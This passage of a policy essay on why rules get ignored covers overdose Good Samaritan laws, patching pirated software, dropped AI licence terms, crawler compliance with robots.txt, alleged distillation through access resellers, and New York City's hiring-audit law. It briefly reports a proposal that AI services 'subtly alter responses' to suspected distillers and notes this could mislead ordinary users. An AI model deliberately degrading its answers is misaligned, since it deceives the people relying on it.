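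This spillover differs from the one that worried Hoover, since people can stop cooperating with the authorities without losing their respect for other laws. The study has two weaknesses as evidence about drug laws, though. It measures distrust from any cause. Also, two of its three statements are about how well the police control crime, so frequent killings may have caused some of the cynicism. The study uses earlier homicide rates to examine change over time, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

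*Race, Legal Cynicism, and the Machine Politics of Drug Law Enforcement* connects the distrust in Chicago's Black neighbourhoods more directly to drugs. Residents wanted protection from drug crime, but the city punished them instead. They could therefore think the police were both too harsh and too ineffective, and less enforcement alone would have addressed only the first complaint. Kirk and Matsuda (2011) use the same distrust to explain why crimes in poor minority neighbourhoods less often lead to an arrest.

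### Calling for help at an overdose

Someone whose friend stops breathing after taking heroin needs an ambulance, but the police may come too, and the caller may be carrying drugs. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, people who break a law don't report each other because an investigation would expose them as well. At an overdose, the same fear can lead to a death by keeping someone from calling for help.

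The GAO's *Drug Misuse* (2021) found Good Samaritan laws, which protect people from some drug charges when they call for help, in 47 states and Washington, D.C. It also reviewed 17 studies of these laws. States that had them tended to have lower death rates from opioid overdoses.

That evidence is encouraging but limited, as the GAO acknowledged. Every state with a Good Samaritan law also had a law making it easier to get naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, so researchers have trouble separating the effects of the two. The economist Daniel Rees and colleagues tried in 2019 and estimated that each kind of law reduced opioid deaths by about a tenth, but the result for Good Samaritan laws could have been due to chance.

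One likely reason for the weak effects is that people don't know about the immunity for those who report an overdose. The GAO found that awareness varied widely among both the public and the police. An officer who has never heard of the immunity may still arrest a caller, which may make the caller's friends less willing to call.

The promise is also complicated. Vermont protects callers from any drug charge, while Alabama protects them only from misdemeanours, such as possessing marijuana for personal use. Illinois covers possession of less than three grams of heroin. Iowa protects someone who supplied the drugs without making a profit, and South Carolina protects someone who supplied them to the victim. Some states rule out arrest, but others rule out only prosecution, or only let the caller raise the emergency as a defence at trial. By 2021 only 17 jurisdictions fully protected people from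 arrest, charge and prosecution over drug equipment such as syringes. A frightened witness can't work through all this while a friend is overdosing. The simplest thing for the caller to know is whether the police will make an arrest, and in many states they might.

### What buyers can't see

Prohibition also makes it harder for people to protect themselves. Legal brewers print the strength of their beer on the bottle, but bootleggers had reasons to sell something stronger and easier to hide. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes prohibition, reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700% under the alcohol ban and the price of spirits by only 270%, so drinkers moved towards spirits.

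MacCoun and Martin give a formula that separates these effects. The total harm from a drug is the number of users, times the quantity each consumes, times the average harm per dose. As an invented example, suppose a ban cuts the number of users by 40% but doubles the harm per dose, because nobody knows how strong the drug is. If each user takes as much as before, total harm becomes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it was. A ban can therefore reduce drug use and still increase total harm. With a small enough rise in harm per dose, the same ban would reduce it.

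Jeffrey Miron, reviewing *Drug War Heresies* for the Independent Institute, agreed with MacCoun and Reuter that many evils people blame on drugs come from prohibition and its enforcement. MacCoun and Martin describe an earlier attempt to sort nearly 50 kinds of drug-related harm by their main cause. For more than half, the main cause was the drug's illegality or the way the authorities enforced it. One harm on the list was the "devaluation of arrest as a moral sanction". If many people have an arrest record for conduct their neighbours accept, an arrest for something worse may carry less shame. This would be the kind of spillover that Nadler studied, but the list classes it as a harm that researchers can't readily quantify.

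At drug-checking services, chemists test samples from users and tell them what the drugs contain. Fiona Measham, a criminologist who helped run such a service at an English music festival in 2016, found that about one in five samples was not what the buyer had paid for. About one in five visitors then handed over other drugs for disposal. The visitors chose to come, so they were probably more careful than most users.

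Drug laws have sometimes forbidden safety precautions. Several American states treated test strips for fentanyl, an extremely strong opioid, as illegal drug equipment until legislators changed the law. A rule meant to prevent harm punished people for checking how dangerous their drugs were. Export controls had a similar effect on companies that removed identity checks from their software.

### Portugal and Oregon

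Portugal stopped treating drug possession for personal use as a crime in July 2001. Someone caught with up to ten days' supply goes before a panel that can impose a fine or suggest treatment, while selling drugs remains a crime. New HIV diagnoses among people who inject drugs fell from roughly a thousand a year when the reform began to about 20 by the late 2010s. The government also expanded treatment and the supply of clean needles, so the fall can't be credited to decriminalisation alone. But users who don't expect a criminal charge have less reason to avoid a clinic.

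In November 2020, 58% of Oregon voters approved Measure 110, which replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs with a $100 fine from February 2021. People could cancel the fine by calling a hotline for a health screening. State auditors found that only about 1% of people ticketed in the first year sought help through the hotline. Ignoring a ticket usually had no consequence, and many people ignored the fine just as many had broken the criminal law it replaced.

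Public drug use became a political issue, and overdose deaths rose. Researchers disagree about whether the reform contributed to the deaths, because fentanyl was spreading through Oregon at about the same time. The legislature made possession a crime again from September 2024. Portugal's panels meet people in person and could offer treatment from the beginning, whereas Oregon relied on a phone number and was slow to pay for new services. These differences may matter more than the legal status of possession, though comparing two places isn't enough to show that.

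### Reporting harm without fear of punishment

The drug case supports one lesson for AI regulation, that punishing people who report harm reduces reporting. The overdose evidence is modest, but it agrees with Acemoglu and Jackson's reasoning and the draft-registration case. The lesson applies to the incident reports that California now requires from frontier AI developers such as OpenAI. Aviation regulators have long given some immunity to people who report mistakes.

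The comparison is much weaker beyond reporting. An addicted person may keep using a drug despite the threat of prison, whereas a company can decide to stop a practice. The distrust in New York and Chicago followed years of personal encounters with police, many of them shaped by race, but frontier developers mostly deal with regulators through lawyers. Findings about neighbourhood violence therefore give little idea of how these developers would react to unfair enforcement.

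Companies also have time to read the terms of a safe harbour, so they are unlikely to overlook its protections. An employee who sees a dangerous failure is more like the overdose witness. The employee may have taken part in the work that caused it, may not know what the law protects, and can lose their job for speaking up even if the company would face no penalty.

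## Unlicensed software, ignored model licences and crawler instructions

Software companies have to decide whether to give security fixes to people who run unlicensed copies of their programs, because those computers also need fixing when someone discovers a flaw. Similarly, Good Samaritan laws help people in danger even when those people are breaking the law.

Pirated software is software copied without the maker's permission. Gray-market software is a genuine copy or activation key sold outside the maker's authorised channels, such as a spare key from a company's bulk licence. Reselling a genuine key often breaks the maker's terms, though some countries allow it.

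Buyers often can't tell whether their software is licensed. Microsoft's *About Genuine Windows* lists common reasons why a copy of Windows fails the company's licence check: a repair shop reinstalled it with a different key, the owner put one copy on several computers, or the seller supplied a counterfeit. *Microsoft Lowers the Boom on Illegal Windows Copies* (Galli, 2005) reports that Microsoft's lead American anti-piracy lawyer expected 12 to 13 million new PCs in the United States to be unlicensed in the coming year, and said many of the buyers wouldn't know.

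### Who counts unlicensed software

The best-known estimates of unlicensed software use come from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which commissions them from the research firm IDC. According to BSA's *Security Threats Rank as Top Reason Not to Use Unlicensed Software*, 43% of the software installed on PCs in 2013 was unlicensed, with a commercial value of $62.7 billion. Revenera, a company that sells tools for detecting unlicensed use, reported BSA's 2017 estimates as 37% and $46.3 billion. National figures vary widely, and DW reported an estimate of 90% for Libya.

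IDC calculates these numbers by subtraction, as BSA's *Methodology* explains. It multiplies the number of PCs that received software by the average number of programs per PC, which it gets partly from surveys. Then it divides the industry's revenue by an average price to estimate the number of legally acquired programs, and counts the rest as unlicensed. Small errors in the price can noticeably change the result. If IDC's average price for 2017 was 10% too high, it counted too few legal programs, and the true rate was about 31%. The method also can't measure the gray market, because a resold spare key has already brought in revenue and would probably count as legal.

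BSA's *Software Management* also includes a chart showing that countries with more unlicensed software encounter more malware. The chart can't show that one causes the other, because poorer countries may have both more unlicensed software and older, less secure computers. But there is a good reason to expect some connection.

### Security updates for people who haven't paid

Computers with unpatched security flaws endanger other computers. The worms Blaster and Conficker spread between Windows machines, licensed and unlicensed alike, through flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. If Microsoft had withheld the fixes from unlicensed users, some would have bought a licence, but the others would have remained vulnerable and spread infections to other machines.

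Suppose a network has 100 computers, 60 of them licensed and 40 not. One in five licensed users never installs security updates, and half of the unlicensed users install them if they can. If everyone can get the updates, 32 computers remain vulnerable: 12 licensed and 20 unlicensed. If only licensed users can, 52 remain vulnerable. Restricting updates to licensed users leaves fewer computers vulnerable only if more than 25 of the 40 unlicensed users respond by buying a licence and then update as often as other customers. These numbers are invented to illustrate how many users a cut-off would have to convert to make the network safer.

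*Let the Pirates Patch?* (August and Tunca, 2008) presents an economic model of the same choice that combines piracy with network security. In the model, a vendor earns more by withholding updates from unlicensed users if the security risk is high and enforcement against piracy is weak, or if consumers are strongly inclined to pirate. If they are less inclined, withholding pays only when enforcement is strong. When installing updates costs users little enough, the vendor earns most by giving them to everyone.

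When enforcement is weak, giving updates to everyone can be best for society, even if a high security risk gives the vendor a reason to withhold them from users of pirated copies. August and Tunca also show that vendors can restrict updates instead of investing in security, which can do significant harm. The restriction presumably works as a substitute because a dangerous pirated copy makes the paid version look better, even if the vendor hasn't improved it.

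But their model doesn't imply that violators should always get safety support. If enforcement is strong, withholding updates from unlicensed users can be best for society. A later model, in *Economic and Policy Implications of Restricted Patch Distribution*, adds a hacker who decides how much effort to put into attacks. In that model, a vendor may respond to the extra danger of pirated copies by raising its price, and restricting updates can lead to more piracy than providing them freely would.

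Microsoft never fully cut off unlicensed users. It began voluntary licence checks in September 2004, and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2004) expected the checks to extend to security updates. When they became mandatory in July 2005, Microsoft withheld other downloads, such as new versions of its media player, from unlicensed users but kept supplying security fixes to everyone. David Lazar, who ran the programme, told Galli that the company was trading off conversions to paid copies against "the public health on the Internet". Childs (2010), in *Who Gets It and Who Doesn’t?*, repeated the policy on Microsoft's security blog and urged people to install the updates "without fear". That suggests some unlicensed users were avoiding the updates because they expected Microsoft to catch them.

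Microsoft's warnings may have contributed to this fear. One told users that their computer could no longer receive "select security upgrades", according to Coding Horror's *You may be a victim of software counterfeiting*. Critical fixes continued, but people who believed the warning may have stopped checking for updates. Microsoft still promises critical security updates for non-genuine copies of Windows but reserves many other updates for paying customers.

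Microsoft also gave people a reason to come forward. Customers who had unknowingly bought a counterfeit could get a genuine copy for free if they sent in the disc, proof of purchase and a report about the seller, which gave Microsoft evidence against counterfeiters. Others could buy a key for $99 or $149, less than the retail price. The music industry's Clean Slate programme, by contrast, offered only a limited promise not to sue.

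Developers of open-weight AI models may face the same choice. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it has released can publish a corrected version or a filter, but it can't install either on other people's machines. If it offered the fix only to people who followed the licence, the others would keep running the flawed model, often in applications used by members of the public who have never heard of the licence.

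### Licence terms that get lost

Some AI models have permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use as long as anyone who passes the work on includes the licence text and the copyright notice. Others have copyleft licences, which require people to share work built on the original under the same terms. Some AI licences forbid particular uses of the model and require anyone who passes it on to impose the same restrictions.

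Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced what happens to these terms. They collected licence labels for about 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for projects that used any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". A project can mention a model without using it, so they analysed the code to confirm that it loaded the model. This left about 136,000 projects and 6,999 models.

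The project's licence conflicted with the model's in 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project. Usually, the developer had put a permissive licence on a project that used a model with restrictive terms. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project that kept that kind of licence. Licences also conflicted in 17.5% of links between datasets and the models trained on them.

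The 35.5% rate depends heavily on how one reads the AI-specific licences. When Jewitt and colleagues used the European Commission's table of compatible licences, which doesn't cover those terms, the rate fell to 3.2%. Projects that replaced AI-specific terms with permissive ones make up 84.9% of the conflicts, and without them the rate would be about 5%. Jewitt and colleagues think an application must include the model's terms even if its own code has a different licence. But many of these projects probably contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face when the program runs, so they never distribute a copy of it. Whether they still have to include the terms depends on the wording of each licence.

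The audit shows that restrictive terms rarely reach the application's own licence, but it doesn't show that over a third of these links are breaches, or why developers dropped the terms. In 86.4% of the conflicts, the researchers' software found another licence that would have let the project keep using the same model, so inattention seems a likelier cause than defiance. The researchers blame convenience, poor understanding of licences and possibly the platforms' default settings.

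Their next audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), supports that explanation. It checked whether works with permissive labels included the licence text and a copyright notice. Only 2.3% of 1,015 datasets and 3.2% of 4,077 models on Hugging Face had both, compared with 74.2% of 16,408 applications on GitHub. Large organisations did no better. Seven of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, had both.

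Programmers on GitHub are used to adding a separate licence file to a project, while Hugging Face treats the licence mainly as a label on the model's page, so the same kind of people may behave very differently on the two sites. If so, changing Hugging Face's upload form might improve compliance more than any lawsuit would.

The figure of seven out of 462 is also a poor measure of lawbreaking, because an organisation that publishes its own model under the Apache licence can't breach its own terms by leaving out the text. But the omission makes it hard for others to comply, since they can't pass on a notice they never received. Even when a model had both documents, only 5.75% of the links to applications preserved the model's copyright notice.

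### Bans on harmful uses

Lost copyright notices mostly matter to lawyers, but the same chain also carries clauses that ban harmful uses. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and 12.1% of those licences restricted how people could use the model. Such restrictions, which apply to Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, typically forbid using the model to deceive or harass people or to make malware.

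Suppose a developer releases a model under a licence that forbids harassment. Someone else trains it further and publishes the result under an MIT label. A small company sees that label, builds a chatbot on the new version, and sells it to a customer who uses it to harass people. Neither the company nor the customer has seen the ban. The first developer might still have a legal claim, but it would have to find them and persuade a court. The legal scholars Henderson and Lemley, whom Jewitt and colleagues cite, argue that many restrictions in AI companies' terms of use are legally fragile.

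A ban that reaches users intact won't stop a determined malware writer. It mainly affects firms that would comply if they read it, but it doesn't reach them if someone drops it when passing the model on. A ban can also give a developer grounds to act against someone who misuses the model.

McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking whether people follow these clauses "severely lacking". A program can scan code to detect that a project uses a certain model, but it can't detect what the project's customers do with it. They warn that without better tools, violations and cynicism about the licences might increase. They don't test this prediction, and they have an interest in the subject because they run a tool for generating such licences.

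Some developers also object to the bans on principle. Open-source advocates believe people should be free to run software for any purpose, and a programmer who agrees may drop a clause because it seems illegitimate.

### Instructions to crawlers

Websites have used robots.txt files since 1994 to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, and an internet standards body formalised the convention in 2022. The files are only requests. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under the standard, their rules "are not a form of access authorization". AI developers use crawlers to collect training data and, increasingly, to look up pages while a model is answering a question.

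Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how crawlers behaved on a busy website at their university, Duke. They posted four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first had almost no restrictions and served as a baseline. The second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third allowed them into only one section of the site, and the fourth told them to stay out entirely. The last two versions exempted eight crawlers, mainly from search engines.

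The researchers scored each crawler from 0 to 1 by the share of its behaviour that fitted the instruction. The average fell from 0.618 for the delay to 0.314 for the single section and 0.261 for the full ban. The best-known AI crawlers differed widely:

| Crawler | Company | Promised to obey? | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
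| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Crawlers overall complied less with stricter instructions, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers complied fully with the strictest one. Part of the fall in average compliance comes from how the researchers measured it. Many crawlers already waited 30 seconds between pages before they were asked to, so they scored well on the delay instruction without changing their behaviour. The researchers also excluded crawlers with fewer than five visits under any version of the instructions, so a crawler that read the ban and stayed away could be missing from the results.

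Nine of 34 crawlers never opened the instruction file during the delay test, and in each of the stricter tests, 15 of 47 didn't open it. On other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week. A low score can therefore mean that nobody programmed the crawler to check the file often enough, though a company that promises to follow it has little excuse for that.

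The test could identify only crawlers that gave a recognisable name, and anyone can give a false one. Kim and colleagues found signs of this for 18 well-known crawlers, though usually in only a handful of visits. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a dispute from August 2025 in which the web-services company Cloudflare reported that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers and changed networks to read sites that had banned its crawler. If a company did this, its named crawler could appear to comply while an undeclared one collected the forbidden pages.

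Crawling a page also doesn't always break a rule. In October 2026 Mehri and colleagues read the crawler instructions on 569 startup companies' websites and found that 82% named no AI crawler. Only 3.2% blocked one that collects training data. They sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers. Startups also want attention more than news publishers do, so the figures don't describe the whole web.

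Publishers that do object have started to block crawlers more broadly. According to an audit that Chowdhury cites, AI restrictions in robots.txt covered almost none of the text in three major training collections in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites. The file can't separate a commercial training crawler from an archive's or a researcher's, so website owners often shut out both. This blocks researchers whose crawlers obey the file but not companies that lie about their crawlers' names.

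Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, has moved from requesting compliance to blocking crawlers. It announced that from 15 September 2026 it would by default block training crawlers from pages with advertising on newly registered sites. This makes it less important whether crawlers follow instructions, but gives one company a great deal of power over who can read the web.

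### Resold access and distillation

Developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT sell access under terms of use that restrict who may use them and forbid customers to use the answers to build competing models. Training a model on another model's answers, called distillation, is common and legitimate when developers apply it to their own models or have permission.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of breaking these terms on a large scale. In their joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026), they alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

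The agencies described a gray market in access. Resellers known as "transfer stations" pass requests to American models, evading limits on customers' locations and hiding who is asking. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions, and automated systems switched to another route when a company blocked one. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory also covers fraudulent accounts. In June, Just Security had quoted an earlier disclosure that DeepSeek employees wrote code to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

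The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and dismissed DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million as misleading, because it left out the data. Their list of American models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. Their list for Moonshot includes an open-weight OpenAI model, which anyone can download without a false account. These problems don't undermine the whole accusation, but they are a reason for caution about its details.

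The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reported. That denial came before the advisory, so it doesn't cover the agencies' claims about particular companies and models.

American threats may not change much. After an earlier White House announcement, Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. A developer in Beijing might also ask why it should respect the terms of companies that trained their models on other people's writing without permission. The crawler evidence only partly supports this objection, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers obeyed instructions to stay off Duke's website.

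Resold access weakens safety measures regardless of what its users think of rules. If an AI company bans someone for trying to make malware, that person can return through a transfer station, and the company sees only the reseller. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has argued that distillation can also remove a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

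One of the agencies' remedies is for AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. This raises the problem that Microsoft faced with unlicensed Windows. A suspected distiller may be an ordinary person using a reseller, who could unknowingly get worse advice about medicine or computer security. If a Chinese developer trains on the altered answers, its customers get the errors too. An AI company could avoid some of this harm by refusing the request, but that would warn the distiller to switch to another route.

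### Whether these habits spread to safety rules

No known study shows that developers who ignore licences, crawler instructions or terms of use become less willing to follow safety rules. The available evidence mostly measures how often people break a rule and includes little about what they do next. For example, a count of missing licences can't show whether developers left them out through carelessness or because they have come to despise rules.

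As a first check, researchers could see whether the publishers in existing licence audits who drop restrictive terms also leave the safety sections of their model pages empty. But a link wouldn't prove spillover, because a student without a lawyer or much time might neglect both. Researchers would need to follow the same publishers over time to see whether neglect of licences came first.

Researchers would have stronger evidence if Hugging Face began to reject uploads without a proper licence file. They could then compare publishers who had to change their habits with those who already complied. If compliance spills over, the first group should also start to write more about safety, which would still be optional. But the change might also prompt people to reread the whole upload form, so it would be useful to check whether they improved sections unrelated to rules as well.

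Researchers could also run an experiment like the one with dice reports, in which people who saw someone lie were more likely to break a similar rule. They could tell a random half of publishers that most others omit licence terms, then count how many in each half describe their model's risks. If 20% normally do so and the message cut that to 15%, the study would need roughly 900 publishers in each half to detect the difference reliably, and Hugging Face has more than enough. Telling publishers about widespread violations might do real damage, so the researchers would need to correct it afterwards.

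There are too few frontier developers for any of these designs to work. The evidence would have to come from inside the companies, in emails or testimony in which someone argues for skipping a safety test because nobody had punished the company, or its rivals, for ignoring another rule. Finding lawyers who treat a licence as a minor commercial risk and a safety law as a serious one would be just as informative. Google and Microsoft were among the organisations that left licence texts off most of their models, yet both publish safety frameworks. That is weak evidence against spillover, since a missing text file is little indication of how a company regards the law.

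## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Missing documents are just as hard to interpret under New York City's law on hiring software. Large employers often receive more applications than their staff can read, so many use software to score or rank candidates. This software can disadvantage one sex or racial group, sometimes because it learned from a company's past decisions. In July 2023 the city became the first government to require audits for such bias in commercial software.

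New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce scores, classifications or recommendations that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement about whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and explain how to ask for a different selection process, though it can usually refuse the request. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

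To measure bias, the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the most successful group. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 52.2% of white men and 42.0% of Black men, so the "impact ratio" for Black men is 0.806. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal regulators generally suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

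The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, postponed it twice while writing the rules and began enforcement on 5 July 2023. That September, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* identified only five companies that had published audit results.

### What 155 students could find

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. According to *Null Compliance*, the search and some follow-up emails to employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any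 notice that an employer sent by email.

The researchers didn't conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. Some probably used no such software, while others may never have heard of the law or still have been looking for an auditor. An employer could also have posted its audit somewhere the students didn't look, or decided to keep a finished audit private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call null compliance.

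The problem is much worse because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, software "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how their managers say they use it, and neither has to justify its answer to anyone. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered.

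A later search found more audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, published by early November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used software to manage applications. Some of that software only stores and sorts applications, and some of the companies may not hire in New York City, so the gap doesn't show how many employers are breaking the law. Many probably ignore it, but nobody can reliably estimate how many.

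### Why an employer might stay silent

An employer that publishes an honest audit under Local Law 144 may give evidence to people who want to sue it. A bad result could also prompt a federal investigation, because no federal agency had promised a safe harbour to employers that published audits under a local law. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may therefore advise employers that breaking Local Law 144 is less risky than obeying it.

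Suppose an insurance company pays for an audit and learns that its hiring software selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.6. In New York, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer can be liable for an AI tool's discriminatory impact unless it can show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business. Say that posting the audit raises the chance of a lawsuit from 1% to 10%, and that a lawsuit would cost $365,000, the amount iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, paid in 2023 to settle the first federal case about bias in a hiring algorithm. The 9-percentage-point increase makes posting cost the insurer $32,850 on average.

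*Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine for silence at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Silence is cheaper unless the insurer has at least a 6% chance of paying that maximum. If a lawsuit would cost $2 million, that threshold rises to about 33%. The probabilities are invented, but the real settlement was smaller than the maximum fine, so an employer can have reason to stay silent without fearing an enormous lawsuit, as long as it expects that the city won't fine it. This matches the earlier model, in which compliance depends on the expected fine.

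A company that doesn't publish its audit still takes some risk, because a court could order it to hand the audit over. It can avoid that risk by never commissioning an audit, or by giving the software's score slightly less weight, which takes the tool outside the law altogether. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which would generally keep the lawyers' analysis confidential.

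Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. Only 2% to 4% of the 386 ratios in the published audits that the Cornell researchers analysed were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 and didn't reply when the researchers asked about it, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove selective publication.

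Unlike New York City's law, Connecticut's, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Employers therefore have a reason to test their software and fix what they find, since they could use the tests in their defence. But they have no duty to publish the results, so outsiders may learn even less than they do in New York City.

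### How good the published audits are

The employer or the software's vendor chooses the auditor. The city's rules bar anyone from auditing a tool if they helped build it, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. Most employers lease their software, so they often lack the data needed for an audit, and auditors have reported trouble getting it. The rules let several employers share an audit that pools their data, as long as each one that has already used the tool contributes its own.

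Gerchick and colleagues judge the audit results inadequate as tests for bias. Some audits combined data in ways readers couldn't follow, some made questionable use of artificial test data, and some didn't measure the tool as employers actually use it. Many lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the audit calculations leave those applicants out. For example, suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.84. If another 100 applicants left the question about sex blank, and all were women the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule.

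The city keeps no public collection of audits, so they are also hard to compare over time. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their study because it disappeared before they could check the data.

### The Comptroller's test calls

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how the department enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department waited for complaints and received only two, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news story. The auditors called 311, the city's public helpline, to test how it handled complaints about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in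 *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Their consulting firm sells help with bias audits, so it benefits when employers worry about enforcement.

A better helpline might not have produced many more complaints. The law is least effective against the employers who ignore it most, because candidates who never learn that software rejected them have nothing to report.

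The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. These violations are unproven, and one company may account for several of them. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office to help decide what counted as a violation.

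All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The city therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply, not those that had posted nothing. Similarly, young men who quietly failed to register for the draft were safer than those who wrote in to say they hadn't registered.

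In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga promised to "maintain a culture of compliance by taking an education-first approach". The Comptroller's audit, published that December, found that the department had done little to educate employers or the public.

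In its reply to the Comptroller's audit, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better, check that employers renew their bias audits each year and consult the technology office. But it refused to study why so few people complain, look for unreported violations or fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had found. If it keeps these promises, it will check employers that publish audits more closely, but employers that publish nothing will still face little risk of enforcement.

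*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department could investigate without one but rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, the city could change its approach without a new law.

### New leadership in 2026

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in January 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The department soon won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in civil penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). But Gibson Dunn's review of the department's new priorities, published in April, doesn't mention the hiring-software law. In August the Washington Legal Foundation was still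 warning employers that compliance could tighten if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

By November, the law firm WilmerHale was telling companies to list their automated hiring tools and expect tougher enforcement (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026). The department had gained money, staff and a research division, and algorithmic decisions were one of its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine appeared at a council hearing in October, soon after setting out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws. Council member Julie Won had also proposed an office in the department that would receive complaints about AI and could recommend penalties but not impose them.

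### A rule that started out ignored

During Prohibition, many people obeyed at first and stopped when they saw how easily others broke the law. Local Law 144 was never widely obeyed. Employers could see within weeks that few others had posted audits, and the department gave them little reason to reconsider over the next two years. Poor compliance habits can therefore form before anyone has grown cynical about a rule.

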